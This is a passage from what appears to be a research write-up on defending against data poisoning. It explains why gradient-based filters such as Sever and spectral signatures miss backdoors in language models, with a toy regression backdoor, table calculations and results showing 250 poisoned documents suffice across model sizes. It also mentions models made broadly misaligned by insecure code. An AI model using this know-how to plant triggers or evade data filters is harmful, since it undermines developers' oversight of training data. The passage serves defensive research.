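Removing the 20% of examples with the highest scores reduced the success of an automated jailbreaking attack by up to 22%. This worked better than having a language model judge which examples were unsafe. A separate test used 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code, and models that had become broadly misaligned after training on the insecure ones. The researchers scored each piece by comparing its gradient with those of the models' harmful answers to unrelated questions. A randomly chosen insecure piece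 scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

This approach can find harmful examples even when they add little to the variance. It is less useful against an unknown backdoor, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target output has no gradients to compare with.

### Why Sever's theorem gives little protection

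Sever's theorem concerns only the clean objective, the average loss over data without the trigger. A model can therefore be at an exact stationary point of this objective and still have a backdoor.

Linear regression with one extra feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the prediction is w·x + ut, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean examples have t = 0, so their gradients with respect to u are zero whatever u is. An attacker adds examples with t = 1 and responses 10 units too high. If the data contain no noise, the base learner fits everything exactly by setting u to 10. All the gradients are then zero, including those of the poisoned examples, so Sever removes nothing. The clean objective is at its minimum, as the theorem allows, but adding the trigger to any input raises its prediction by 10.

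Poisoned examples do not need large gradients to plant a backdoor that leaves clean predictions unchanged, because they do not have to counteract the gradients of the clean data.

Clean data can also vary greatly along some directions. In the spectral signatures experiments, the three largest singular values for clean bird images were 1,194, 1,116 and 968, and adding poisoned planes raised the largest to 1,613. If there had been 50 poisoned planes instead of an assumed 500, with the same distance between the means, they would have added variance equal to only about a sixth of the clean variance in the top direction. That direction would mostly have reflected differences among birds. These figures are for representations, but last-layer gradients are representations multiplied by prediction errors, so the gradients may well have the same problem.

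Finally, a backdoor may need so few examples that they have almost no effect on the variance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. When they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

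For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. By the earlier calculation, a share ε of poisoned gradients at distance a adds about εa² to the variance. The table treats the share of text as the share of examples and uses the variance limit of 12σ² from Sever's proof. If clean gradients account for σ², the poisoned ones must add 11σ² before the filter acts.

| Poisoned share | Variance added at a distance of 100σ | Distance needed to add 11σ² |
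|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500σ² | 15σ |
| 1% | 100σ² | 33σ |
| 0.0035% (250 documents, 600 million parameters) | 0.35σ² | 560σ |
| 0.00016% (250 documents, 13 billion parameters) | 0.016σ² | 2,600σ |

Deleting the longest gradients wouldn't help, because clean gradients spread evenly over 13 billion parameters are typically about 114,000σ long. Sever's theorem is strongest when ε is this small, since it allows an error of order σ√ε, or about 0.0013σ. But the theorem bounds error on the clean objective, not the model's response to the trigger.

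Dividing the data into groups makes small numbers of poisoned examples easier to detect. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 250 poisoned images were 0.5% of the dataset but about 5% of the target class. Pretraining text usually has no class labels to group by. GradSentry scores each example separately, so it doesn't need poisoned examples to be a large share of the data, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on pretraining. If it mainly detects long answers, it would probably fail on pretraining data, because ordinary documents also contain hundreds of tokens.
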